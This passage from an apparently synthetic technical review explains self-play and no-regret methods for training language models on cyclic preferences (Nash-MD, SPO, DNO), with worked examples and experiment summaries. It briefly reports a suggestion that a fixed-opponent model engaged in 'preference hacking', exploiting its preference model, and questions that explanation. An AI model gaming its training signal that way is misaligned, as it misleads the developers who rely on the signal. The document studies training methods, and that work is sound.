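# Self-play and no-regret methods for training language models on cyclic preferences

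## Preference cycles, scalar rewards and the Nash policy

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward the answers that judges choose. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Standard methods convert these choices into one score per answer and then train the model to score highly. Scores rank answers from worst to best, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Since late 2023, several research groups have instead sought a model that no rival beats more than half the time. They search for it by self-play, in which the model competes with itself or its earlier versions, and they take their update rules from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against a changing opponent.

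### Policies and comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy and written π(y | x).

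The training data consist of comparisons between answers. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls whatever makes the choice, whether a human annotator or a language model, a "preference oracle". The preference function P(y beats y' | x) is the probability that the oracle picks answer y over answer y' for prompt x. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. P(y beats y' | x) and P(y' beats y | x) must sum to one, so an answer wins half the time against itself. Researchers speak of general preferences when they assume nothing more than this.

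Preference training usually starts from a model that already writes competent text, and developers want to keep that competence. They call the starting model the reference policy, μ, and measure how far the trained policy, π, has moved from it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) over answers y sampled from π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows without limit as π shifts probability onto answers that μ almost never gives. Training subtracts τ (tau) times this divergence from whatever it maximises, so a larger τ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference.

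### One score per answer

Standard training adds a strong assumption about the preference function, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each answer has a score r(x, y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this produces exactly the logistic function σ.

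In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score r(x, y), by choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the policy to maximise its average score minus τ times its KL divergence from μ. The best policy for that objective is π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Bradley-Terry as the canonical choice for the reward model and as an approximation that often works well.

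Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model by running the closed form backwards. If the best policy has that form, then the score of an answer equals τ · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. For a comparison in which y beat y', this leaves the loss

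−log σ( τ · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) − τ · log(π(y' | x) / μ(y' | x)) ),

which a developer can minimise directly on the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum whenever Bradley-Terry holds. DPO still fits one number per answer; the number just sits inside the policy.

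If A beats B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r gives each answer a single reward, preferences cannot form a cycle. This probability exceeds one half exactly when r(A) > r(B). A cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A would therefore require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

The argument still holds if σ is replaced by any other increasing function. Bradley-Terry also rules out some preferences that contain no cycles, because it makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, then A has to beat C at 36 to 1, or about 97% of the time.

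### A cycle without a confused voter

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every person ranks the answers consistently, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C in the first group, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues give the same construction with three people who each assign numerical scores to three responses, and each response again beats the next in the cycle with probability 2/3.

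Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives a simple example with 900 voters and three alternatives, in which one alternative beats each of the others by 600 votes to 300. A Condorcet winner is the obvious best answer in its set, but a set whose top answers form a cycle has no obvious best answer. Researchers only began to properly measure how often this happens with language-model answers in 2025 and 2026.

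### What a reward model does with a cycle

Suppose that for some prompt A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Condorcet's groups, whose members each have a consistent ranking, could not produce such lopsided figures. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in such a group the three percentages cannot sum to more than 200, and here they sum to 230. Some of the judges must therefore have cyclic preferences themselves. As evidence that this can happen, Wu and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 work, which found inconsistent choices in individuals whose decisions responded to several factors. A general preference function also allows these percentages, and their lopsidedness makes the differences between training methods easy to see.

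| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce this table, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when judges see all pairs equally often, these scores rank answers by average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real network has that freedom, but the theorem still identifies the ranking that the training objective favors.

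In the example, the fitted scores rank the answers A, B, C and imply that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time and A beats C 67% of the time. The last figure should be 40%. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A, so it loses 60% to 40% to a policy that always answers C. A KL penalty of ordinary strength changes little. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the best policy still answers A 99.5% of the time. DPO fitted to the same comparisons gives the same policy because it fits the same scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that DPO inherits the aggregation problem of the reward model it replaces.

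The ranking also depends on which pairs the judges see. Munos and colleagues proved a version of the win-rate result for any sampling policy, in which the fitted model matches each answer's true average win rate against the policy that generated the data. The scores therefore change with the data, even if nobody's preferences do. In the example, C overtakes A once judges see the C–A pair more than three and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. A language model that gives A and C equally often, and B less than one time in eight, produces such data by itself, and a model that has learned to avoid B may well behave like that. A preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts the winner, does not have this weakness in the ideal case, though Munos and colleagues concede that with finite data its accuracy still depends on what it has seen.

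Near-copies cause a related problem, which matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. If C is replaced with three paraphrases that tie with one another, the average win rates become 52.5% for A, 62.5% for B and 45% for each version of C. The reward model now ranks B first, even though B loses to A nine times out of ten.

A scalar reward can fail to pick the majority's choice even when there is no cycle. Suppose three people out of five rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against each rival. But B has an average win rate of 70%, since everybody puts it above C, so a Bradley-Terry fit on evenly sampled pairs scores B highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward training inherits from the Borda count. It also credits Dai and Fleisig with an objection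 to the whole analogy with voting: an election has a short list of candidates, whereas the possible outputs of a language model form a vast structured space, and the model changes as the data come in.

### The preference game

A developer could drop the score and train directly for a high win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed this as identity preference optimisation (IPO). The policy maximises its chance of beating the fixed policy that generated the data, minus the usual KL penalty. IPO fixes a defect of DPO. If y beats y' in every comparison, fitting Bradley-Terry requires an infinite score gap, and the best policy then never gives y', however large the penalty weight τ is. With only a few comparisons per pair, y can win them all by chance even if its true win rate is 80%. Win rates stay between zero and one, so under IPO the penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

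But IPO trains against a fixed opponent, which is not enough when preferences are cyclic. Against an opponent that gives A, B and C equally often, the best reply is A. Against A the best reply is C, against C it is B, and against B it is A again, so a developer who keeps training against the latest winner will repeat this cycle.

The solution is to treat the opponent as a second player who also chooses well. Write P(π beats π') for the probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π', averaged over prompts. One player picks π and receives P(π beats π'), while the other picks π' and receives 1 − P(π beats π'), so one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The goal is to find the policy with the best guarantee, the π that maximises the minimum of P(π beats π') over all rivals π'.

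That guarantee is always 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the other can hold that player to. Because both players have the same options and their payoffs sum to one, this shared value must be 1/2. So for any preference function, cyclic or not, there is a policy, called a Nash policy, that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

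In the example it answers A with probability 3/8, B with probability 1/8 and C with probability 1/2. Checking it against each single answer is enough, because a rival who mixes answers only averages these results:

- A wins 3/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 90% + 1/2 × 40% = 50%.
- B wins 3/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 50% + 1/2 × 80% = 50%.
- C wins 3/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% + 1/2 × 50% = 50%.

In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B beats C by 60 points, C beats A by 20, and A beats B by 80, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 60:20:80. C has the lowest average win rate but is the most frequent answer, because it is the only one that beats A.

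The Nash policy wins at least 50% of the time on average against any rival. A policy that always answers A can guarantee only 40%, one that always answers C only 20%, and one that always answers B only 10%. The Nash policy's guarantee comes with a lower win rate against some rivals. Against one who always answers B, for example, it wins 50% of the time, while always answering A would win 90%. Whether a random draw from the mixture is good for a person who asks only one question is a separate issue, and people disagree about it.

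Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also changes more gradually as the population changes. They consider three types of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. As the share of one type passes through one third, the reward maximiser jumps from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the probabilities of the Nash policy shift smoothly. However, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small change in the population can move the equilibrium even when the majority still prefers the same answer in every pair.

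Two further examples from Munos and colleagues show why it matters to compare policies as well as answers. In one, the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins, so the answers are fully ordered. One policy picks evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The Nash policy always gives 9 and would beat all three. The cycle appears only among policies that cannot make that choice.

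The other example satisfies Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 for three answers. Without restrictions, the answer with score log 9 is best for both reward and win rate. Now suppose the policy must give the answer with score 0 twice as often as the answer with score log 9. The highest average reward then comes from using just these two, in proportions 2/3 and 1/3. But always giving the answer with score log 2 beats that mixture with probability 50/99. So maximising a correct score and maximising the chance of winning can favour different policies when the policy is constrained. A KL penalty is a softer constraint of this kind.

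### Older names for the same object

Voting theorists knew the Nash policy, which they call a maximal lottery, long before anyone trained a language model. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces it to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). Fishburn's *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* used ballots on pairs of alternatives to construct a lottery that is socially as preferred as every other lottery. The majority margin of x over y is the share of voters who favour x over y minus the share who favour y over x. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. A margin of zero is a win rate of one half, so maximal lotteries are the same as Nash policies. Kreweras's version used only the winner of each pairwise contest and ignored the size of the margin. In the A-B-C example, it gives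 each answer probability 1/3, and that mixture loses to A 60% of the time.

Brandl and colleagues also give the best argument for choosing the maximal lottery over other rules. They show that it is the only voting rule that meets two demands. First, if two separate electorates choose the same outcome, their union should choose it too. Second, adding variants of an alternative should not affect the other alternatives' chances, and the variants should share their joint probability in the proportions they would get in a contest among themselves. Borda's rule meets the first demand and several Condorcet-style rules meet the second, but no rule without lotteries meets both. In the example with three paraphrases of C, the maximal lottery leaves A at 3/8 and B at 1/8, and the paraphrases divide C's 1/2 among themselves.

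The maximal lottery randomises only if there is no Condorcet winner. It is almost always unique, and an odd number of voters with strict preferences guarantees this. According to Brandl and colleagues, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered it between 1992 and 2010. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) introduced the name to the literature on language models.

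Machine learning researchers reached the idea through the dueling-bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues formulated in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two actions, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best action. The motivating case was web search, where users' clicks are a more reliable guide to which of two rankings is better than to how good either is. Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues argued that this assumption often fails, especially when the learner chooses among a large set of policies. They proposed the "von Neumann winner" instead, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Other papers use the term "minimax winner" for the same concept.

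The setting Dudík and colleagues studied already contained most of what preference training needs. The learner sees a context, such as a description of the user, before it acts, and for a language model the prompt can serve as that context. They also suggested finding the winner without solving the game outright, by running two copies of a no-regret algorithm against each other. Such an algorithm chooses repeatedly, and its average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero. Their simplest version needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, which is astronomically large for a language model, so the method had to be adapted before anyone could train a language model with it.

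## 2023 to early 2024: self-play as a way to find the Nash policy

Two groups adapted Dudík and colleagues' idea to neural networks. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released Nash-MD in December 2023. A month later, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play preference optimisation, or SPO. (Wu and colleagues later gave their own method, SPPO, the same full name.) Both methods rely on the fact that, in a preference game, a policy playing against a copy of itself wins exactly half the time.

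### From regret to equilibrium

Take a single prompt and suppose that training runs for T rounds. In round t the policy is π_t, and it plays against itself. The payoff of an answer y is P(y beats π_t), its chance of beating an answer drawn from the current policy. Regret compares what the policy earned over all rounds with what the best single answer would have earned against the same opponents:

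Regret(T) = max over y of [ Σ P(y beats π_t) ] − Σ P(π_t beats π_t), with both sums over t = 1, ..., T.

A no-regret algorithm drives Regret(T) / T to zero even when the opponent changes every round, as it does in self-play.

Every term in the second sum is 1/2, so the sum is T/2. Now let π̄ be the average iterate, the policy that picks one of π_1, ..., π_T at random and answers from it. The average of P(y beats π_t) over the rounds is then just P(y beats π̄). Dividing the regret by T gives

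max over y of P(y beats π̄) = 1/2 + Regret(T) / T.

No single answer beats π̄ more often than this, so no rival policy does either. As the average regret shrinks, π̄ approaches a Nash policy. The argument doesn't require scores or any assumption about cycles, and it works with any no-regret algorithm.

Swamy and colleagues prove this result in slightly different units. They measure preferences from −1 to 1 and bound the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. In self-play the two gains are equal, so their bound is twice the average regret.

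The guarantee covers only the average. The final policy π_T may keep circling the equilibrium without getting closer.

### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret rule for a finite list of options is multiplicative weights, which Freund and Schapire called Hedge in 1997. For preference games it is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)).

Each update increases every answer's probability by a factor that depends on its current win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger step size η makes the changes larger.

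If the initial policy in the A-B-C example gives each answer a third of the time, A wins against it 60% of the time, B 46.7% and C 43.3%. With η = 1, the growth factors are 1.82, 1.59 and 1.54. After rescaling, the new policy gives A 36.7% of the time, B 32.2% and C 31.1%.

This first step takes C further from its Nash probability of one half. Against a uniform opponent, the payoffs rank the answers by average win rate, so the step favours the same answer as a reward model would. Self-play differs from training on a reward model in later steps, because its payoffs change with the policy. C's payoff rises above 50% when A is more than three times as frequent as B. B's payoff rises above 50% when C is more than 4/3 as frequent as A, and A's does when B is more than a quarter as frequent as C. At the Nash policy, where A, B and C have probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, all three ratios equal these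 thresholds, so every answer has a payoff of 50%.

The regret bound comes from tracking the distance between π_t and any fixed rival π'. One step of multiplicative weights changes it as follows:

KL(π', π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π', π_t) − η · [P(π' beats π_t) − 1/2] + η²/8.

If the rival is winning more than half the time, the policy moves towards it, apart from an error of at most η²/8. KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so a rival cannot keep winning for long. Adding up the T inequalities gives

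Σ [P(π' beats π_t) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π', π_1) / η + ηT/8.

With N possible answers and a uniform start, the initial distance is at most log N. Setting η = √(8 log N / T) then bounds the regret by √(T log N / 2). Swamy and colleagues use a looser bound, equivalent to 2√(T log N) in these units, with the same dependence on T and N.

For three answers, about 5,500 rounds are enough to guarantee that no rival beats the average policy more than 51% of the time. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, a language model has about e^1176 possible answers of 100 tokens, and the same guarantee takes nearly six million rounds. The number of rounds grows so much more slowly than the number of answers because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the latter. Starting from a competent model also helps, since 100,000 rounds are enough against rivals within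 a KL divergence of 20 from the starting policy. But in each round the learner must know the win rate of every possible answer, which no one can compute for a language model.

Multiplicative weights can also be written as an optimisation problem:

π_{t+1} = the π that maximises η · P(π beats π_t) − KL(π, π_t).

The new policy should do well against the current one without moving too far from it. Online mirror descent is the general family of such updates, and the designer chooses how to measure distance. Using KL divergence as the distance gives the multiplicative weights update.

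### Nash-MD: playing against a blend with the reference policy

Munos and colleagues wanted the final policy itself to converge, because storing many past copies of a language model takes too much memory. They also wanted a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ. A trained preference model is usually most accurate on answers like those it has seen, and μ may be a policy that developers already know to be safe. They therefore changed the game. In the regularised game the first player receives

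P_τ(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π', μ),

so that each player pays for its own distance from μ. This game always has exactly one equilibrium. There the policy satisfies π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / τ), which is the formula for the best policy in RLHF with the score replaced by the win rate against the policy itself.

The equilibrium can differ noticeably from the original Nash policy. In the A-B-C example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, it answers A 47.8% of the time, B 15.9% and C 36.3%, so A replaces C as the most frequent answer. Even so, the best reply to it, always answering A, wins only 52.7% of the time. Under the same penalty, the scalar-reward policy loses to C nearly 60% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.01 changes the equilibrium to about 39% A, 12% B and 49% C.

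To find this equilibrium, Nash-MD first blends the current policy with the reference policy:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. An answer therefore becomes rare in the blend if either policy almost never gives it. The algorithm then takes a multiplicative-weights step that starts from the blend and also uses it as the opponent:

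π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t^μ)).

Ordinary online mirror descent on the regularised game is almost the same. It too starts from the blend, but it measures win rates against the current policy π_t. Nash-MD changes only the opponent, and this change makes the proof work. Write π*_τ for the regularised equilibrium. Pulling the policy towards μ adds a term to the bound that involves KL(π_t^μ, μ), and the multiplicative-weights step adds one that involves P(π*_τ beats π_t^μ). Since both refer to the blend, they combine into 1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ beats π_t^μ). This cannot be positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses the regularised game. What remains is

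KL(π*_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ, π_t) + 2η².

Each step now shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed fraction, apart from an error that is smaller when η is smaller. If the step size falls as η_t = 2 / (τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This bound holds for the last iterate, so a developer can discard every earlier policy.

Munos and colleagues compare this rate with that of MTPO, Shani and colleagues' method for multi-turn conversations, which uses the online mirror descent version of the update. MTPO's last iterate also converges, but the bound on its speed gets worse as the reference policy's smallest non-zero probability falls, and for a language model that probability is tiny. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability.

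According to the bound, a developer who lowers the penalty weight τ to get closer to the original game needs more training steps. The bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 from the regularised equilibrium after about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1, but only after about eight million at τ = 0.01.

### The summarisation experiment

The version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues trained departs from the one they analysed. For each prompt, the current policy writes one answer y and the blended policy writes another, y'. A preference model compares them, and the training step changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

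P(y beats y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)).

Answers that win more than half the time therefore become more likely, unless they have already become much more likely than they were under μ. This update is a single gradient step, whereas the theory assumes that each round's optimisation runs to completion. Nobody can compute the geometric mixture over whole answers, so the program approximates it by mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time. The theory also sets the weight of μ in the blend to ητ, which falls towards zero as training proceeds, but the experiment uses a separate, fixed setting β.

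The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The group trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched human choices on about 78% of the test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. The group trained every policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same supervised summariser, which also served as μ. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

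At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, so the method is plain self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always the starting model.

| β | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF model | Wins against self-play model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
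| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The model with β = 0.125 beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time and also beat each of the other twelve models. Large values of β clearly hurt performance. The evidence that a little blending is better than none is weaker, because the win rates fluctuate between β = 0 and β = 0.5. The stated margin covers only the choice of summaries, not differences between training runs, and 0.125 was the best of several settings.

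Munos and colleagues suggest that the fixed-opponent model was weak because of "preference hacking", meaning that it may have learned to exploit the preference model in comparisons with the starting summariser. Their scores under the training preference model count against this explanation. With the KL penalty included, the fixed-opponent model scored 0.933 against the starting model and the β = 0.125 model scored 0.986, so the fixed-opponent model did worse on the quantity it was trained to maximise. Perhaps a model learns little more from an opponent once it wins nearly every comparison. If so, the benefit of self-play here comes from a stronger opponent and has nothing to do with cycles.

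The researchers who reported the 59.8% wrote that their aim was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". They trained Nash-MD against a preference model and RLHF against a reward model, so the result partly reflects which model was better. They also did not try to tune the methods thoroughly. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues report the figure as Nash learning's win rate over RLHF, without the original group's reservation. They say the method's drawback is that it has to solve a game, which is harder than minimising a loss.

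The experiment shows that Nash-MD can train a language model about as well as RLHF. It does not test the motivation for the method, because nobody checked whether the preferences over summaries contained cycles.

### SPO: one policy plays both sides

With neural networks, running two learners requires holding two models in memory, and training is often unstable because each model's opponent keeps changing. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second learner is unnecessary.

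Suppose both learners start with the same policy and use the same update rule, which depends on the win rate of each answer against the other learner's policy. Because the two policies are identical, these win rates are too, so both learners make the same update and stay identical in every later round. If the rule uses randomness, they can share the random draws. One learner playing against itself therefore produces the same sequence of policies as two learners playing each other.

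Swamy and colleagues also describe SPO as reinforcement learning with a reward that changes during training. An answer's reward is its win rate against the current policy, so the reward falls when the policy learns to give answers that beat that answer. A standard reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes.

SPO estimates this win rate from samples, since it can't be computed exactly for a language model. For each prompt, the policy generates k answers, the preference oracle compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the other k − 1. Suppose the policy in the A-B-C example produces A, A, B and C. Each A ties with the other A, beats B 90% of the time and beats C 40% of the time, so its reward is 0.60. C earns 0.47 and B earns 0.33. These rewards go to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which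 limits how far each update can move the policy. SPO therefore needs no reward model and only a small change to existing training code.

The method needs at least two answers per prompt and an oracle that can judge new answers during training. A preference model or a language-model judge can do this easily, but human judges take longer. When humans are judging, Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while each batch of comparisons is collected, and they show that the guarantee still holds if the batches are small relative to the length of training.

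SPO with multiplicative weights also converges faster when one policy beats all others by a clear margin and no match between the others is more lopsided than that margin. It then approaches the winning policy at a rate of about 1/T, rather than the general 1/√T. However, the faster bound grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the general bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the faster bound is of little use for a language model.

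### Tests on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues used continuous-control tasks, in which a policy moves a simulated body, instead of training a language model. The oracle compared whole trajectories (records of everything the body did in an episode). These tasks have no prompts, so the program could compare each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones.

The baseline kept training its reward model on new comparisons and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as SPO, so the experiment isolates whether to fit a reward model to new comparisons or use them directly. The continued training made the baseline harder to beat, since it consistently got worse when the group froze the reward model partway through.

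In the first test, the oracle always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, which is the ideal case for a reward model. SPO learned at least as much as the baseline from the same number of simulation steps. It also made about 1 million calls to the oracle, compared with the baseline's 2.5 million, though the group had tuned neither method to save calls.

Next, the oracle gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability. SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many comparisons, so individual mistakes largely cancel out, whereas SPO passes each mistake straight into the reward. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that SPO is robust to "stochastic preferences". The weakness matters for language models because human judges often disagree. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training a preference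 model on the comparisons might recover the averaging effect, but they did not test this.

SPO's advantage was clearest with non-Markovian preferences, in which the value of an action depends on what happened earlier or on when it happens. The oracle preferred trajectories with a high total reward, as long as the reward earned in the last quarter of the episode stayed below a limit. A policy that earns reward at a constant rate can earn at most four times that limit in total. SPO consistently exceeded this total by earning reward quickly at first and then more slowly, while the baseline often failed to exceed it.

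The baseline's reward model scored each moment from the current state and action alone, so it could not represent a rule about the last quarter of an episode. Reward models for language models take the prompt and the complete answer as input, so they do not have this limitation. The result is good evidence for judging trajectories as a whole, but it gives little evidence about whether SPO would beat a language model's reward model. The group also ran SPO on preferences built to form cycles, the case the theory was designed for.

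Their theory also allows a third possibility, that ordinary RLHF or DPO might approximate self-play if developers repeat it often enough, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy each time. The fitted scores would then reflect how well answers do against the current policy, much as SPO's rewards do. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that such a procedure might find the Nash policy on average. If so, part of the benefit of self-play would come from fresh data, and scalar-reward methods could get that part too.

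### An average of policies or a different game

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all policies from training. To use that average, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each prompt. Swamy and colleagues point out that a mixture of policies is itself a policy, so in principle a single model could replace the collection. But no simple operation on the weights of several neural networks produces a network that behaves like their mixture.

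Munos and colleagues tried Nash-EMA, an approximation that takes less compute, in which the opponent uses a running average of the weights from training. The final models from two such runs beat the RLHF model only 46.8% and 32.0% of the time. The models with the averaged weights won 47.7% and 51.0% of the time, still well short of the best Nash-MD model. In practice, SPO returns the single checkpoint that does best on validation data, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

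Nash-MD avoids the average by solving the regularised game. Its final policy converges, but to an equilibrium that depends on μ and τ as well as on the preferences. In the A-B-C example, a rival gains less than three percentage points from this at τ = 0.1. In general, a rival π beats the regularised equilibrium with probability at most 1/2 + τ · KL(π, μ). This bound is useful for rivals that resemble the reference policy, but if μ almost never gives the rival's answers, the KL term can exceed one half, which makes the bound useless.

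The convergence bound was also of little use at the scale of the summarisation experiment. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it allows a KL divergence of 12.5 from the regularised equilibrium, large enough that the two policies could have almost no answers in common. Even this bound did not apply to the trained version, which differed too much from the analysed algorithm.

Both groups also used reinforcement learning to approximate an update that they could write exactly but not compute. Swamy and colleagues gave the multiplicative-weights formula for prompts and answers but left it to others to find an approximation that works for large language models.

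## Spring 2024: DNO and SPPO turn the self-play update into a training loss

Two groups found such an approximation within a few months. Both dropped the reinforcement learning step and wrote the multiplicative-weights update as a loss that a developer can minimise on a fixed batch of answers, much as in DPO. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced DNO in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), and Wu and colleagues followed with SPPO a month later.

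### The sum over all answers

Written out in full, the multiplicative-weights update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ π_t(y') · exp(η · P(y' beats π_t)).

The sum runs over every possible answer y' to the prompt, and dividing by Z_t makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t.

A program can compute the left side for any answer and candidate policy by adding the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens under the two models. It can estimate the win rate by asking the oracle to compare y with a few other answers from π_t. But it cannot add up all the terms of Z_t, and sampling gives a poor estimate of Z_t when η is large, because a few rare answers with high win rates can dominate the sum.

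Swamy and colleagues used reinforcement learning because it never needs Z_t. Rosset and colleagues object that PPO needs new answers from the policy after every small update, and that its gradients are noisy unless the program also learns a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect for each prompt. In self-play the reward changes along with the policy, so the program has to keep the policy, reward and baseline consistent with one another as all three change.

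### DNO: the sum cancels in a pair

Z_t is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Subtracting the equation for one answer, y2, from the equation for another, y1, therefore removes it:

(1/η) · [ log(π_{t+1}(y1) / π_t(y1)) − log(π_{t+1}(y2) / π_t(y2)) ] = P(y1 beats π_t) − P(y2 beats π_t).

DPO gets rid of its prompt-dependent term in the same way. Let D(π) stand for the left side with a candidate policy π in place of π_{t+1}, and let G stand for the right side, the gap between the two win rates. DNO converts both into numbers between zero and one with the logistic function and measures their mismatch with the cross-entropy loss:

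−σ(G) · log σ(D(π)) − σ(−G) · log σ(−D(π)).

For each pair, this loss reaches its minimum when D(π) = G. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is the exact multiplicative-weights update, because the ratios between the probabilities determine the probabilities themselves.

The loss uses each answer's win rate against the current policy, not the result of a direct match between the two answers. In the A-B-C example with a uniform policy, A wins 60% of the time and C wins 43.3%, so G is 0.167. With η = 1, DNO raises the probability of A relative to C by 18%, even though C beats A in 60% of their direct matches. A has this advantage only because it does so well against B. Once the policy produces B less than one time in eight, G changes sign and DNO starts to favour C. A DPO update on direct comparisons of A and C would favour C from the start.

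If the model is flexible enough, the minimum is also the same wherever the two answers come from, so the program can generate a large batch of answers, train on it for a while and then generate the next batch. It can also add answers from a stronger model.

### The guarantees

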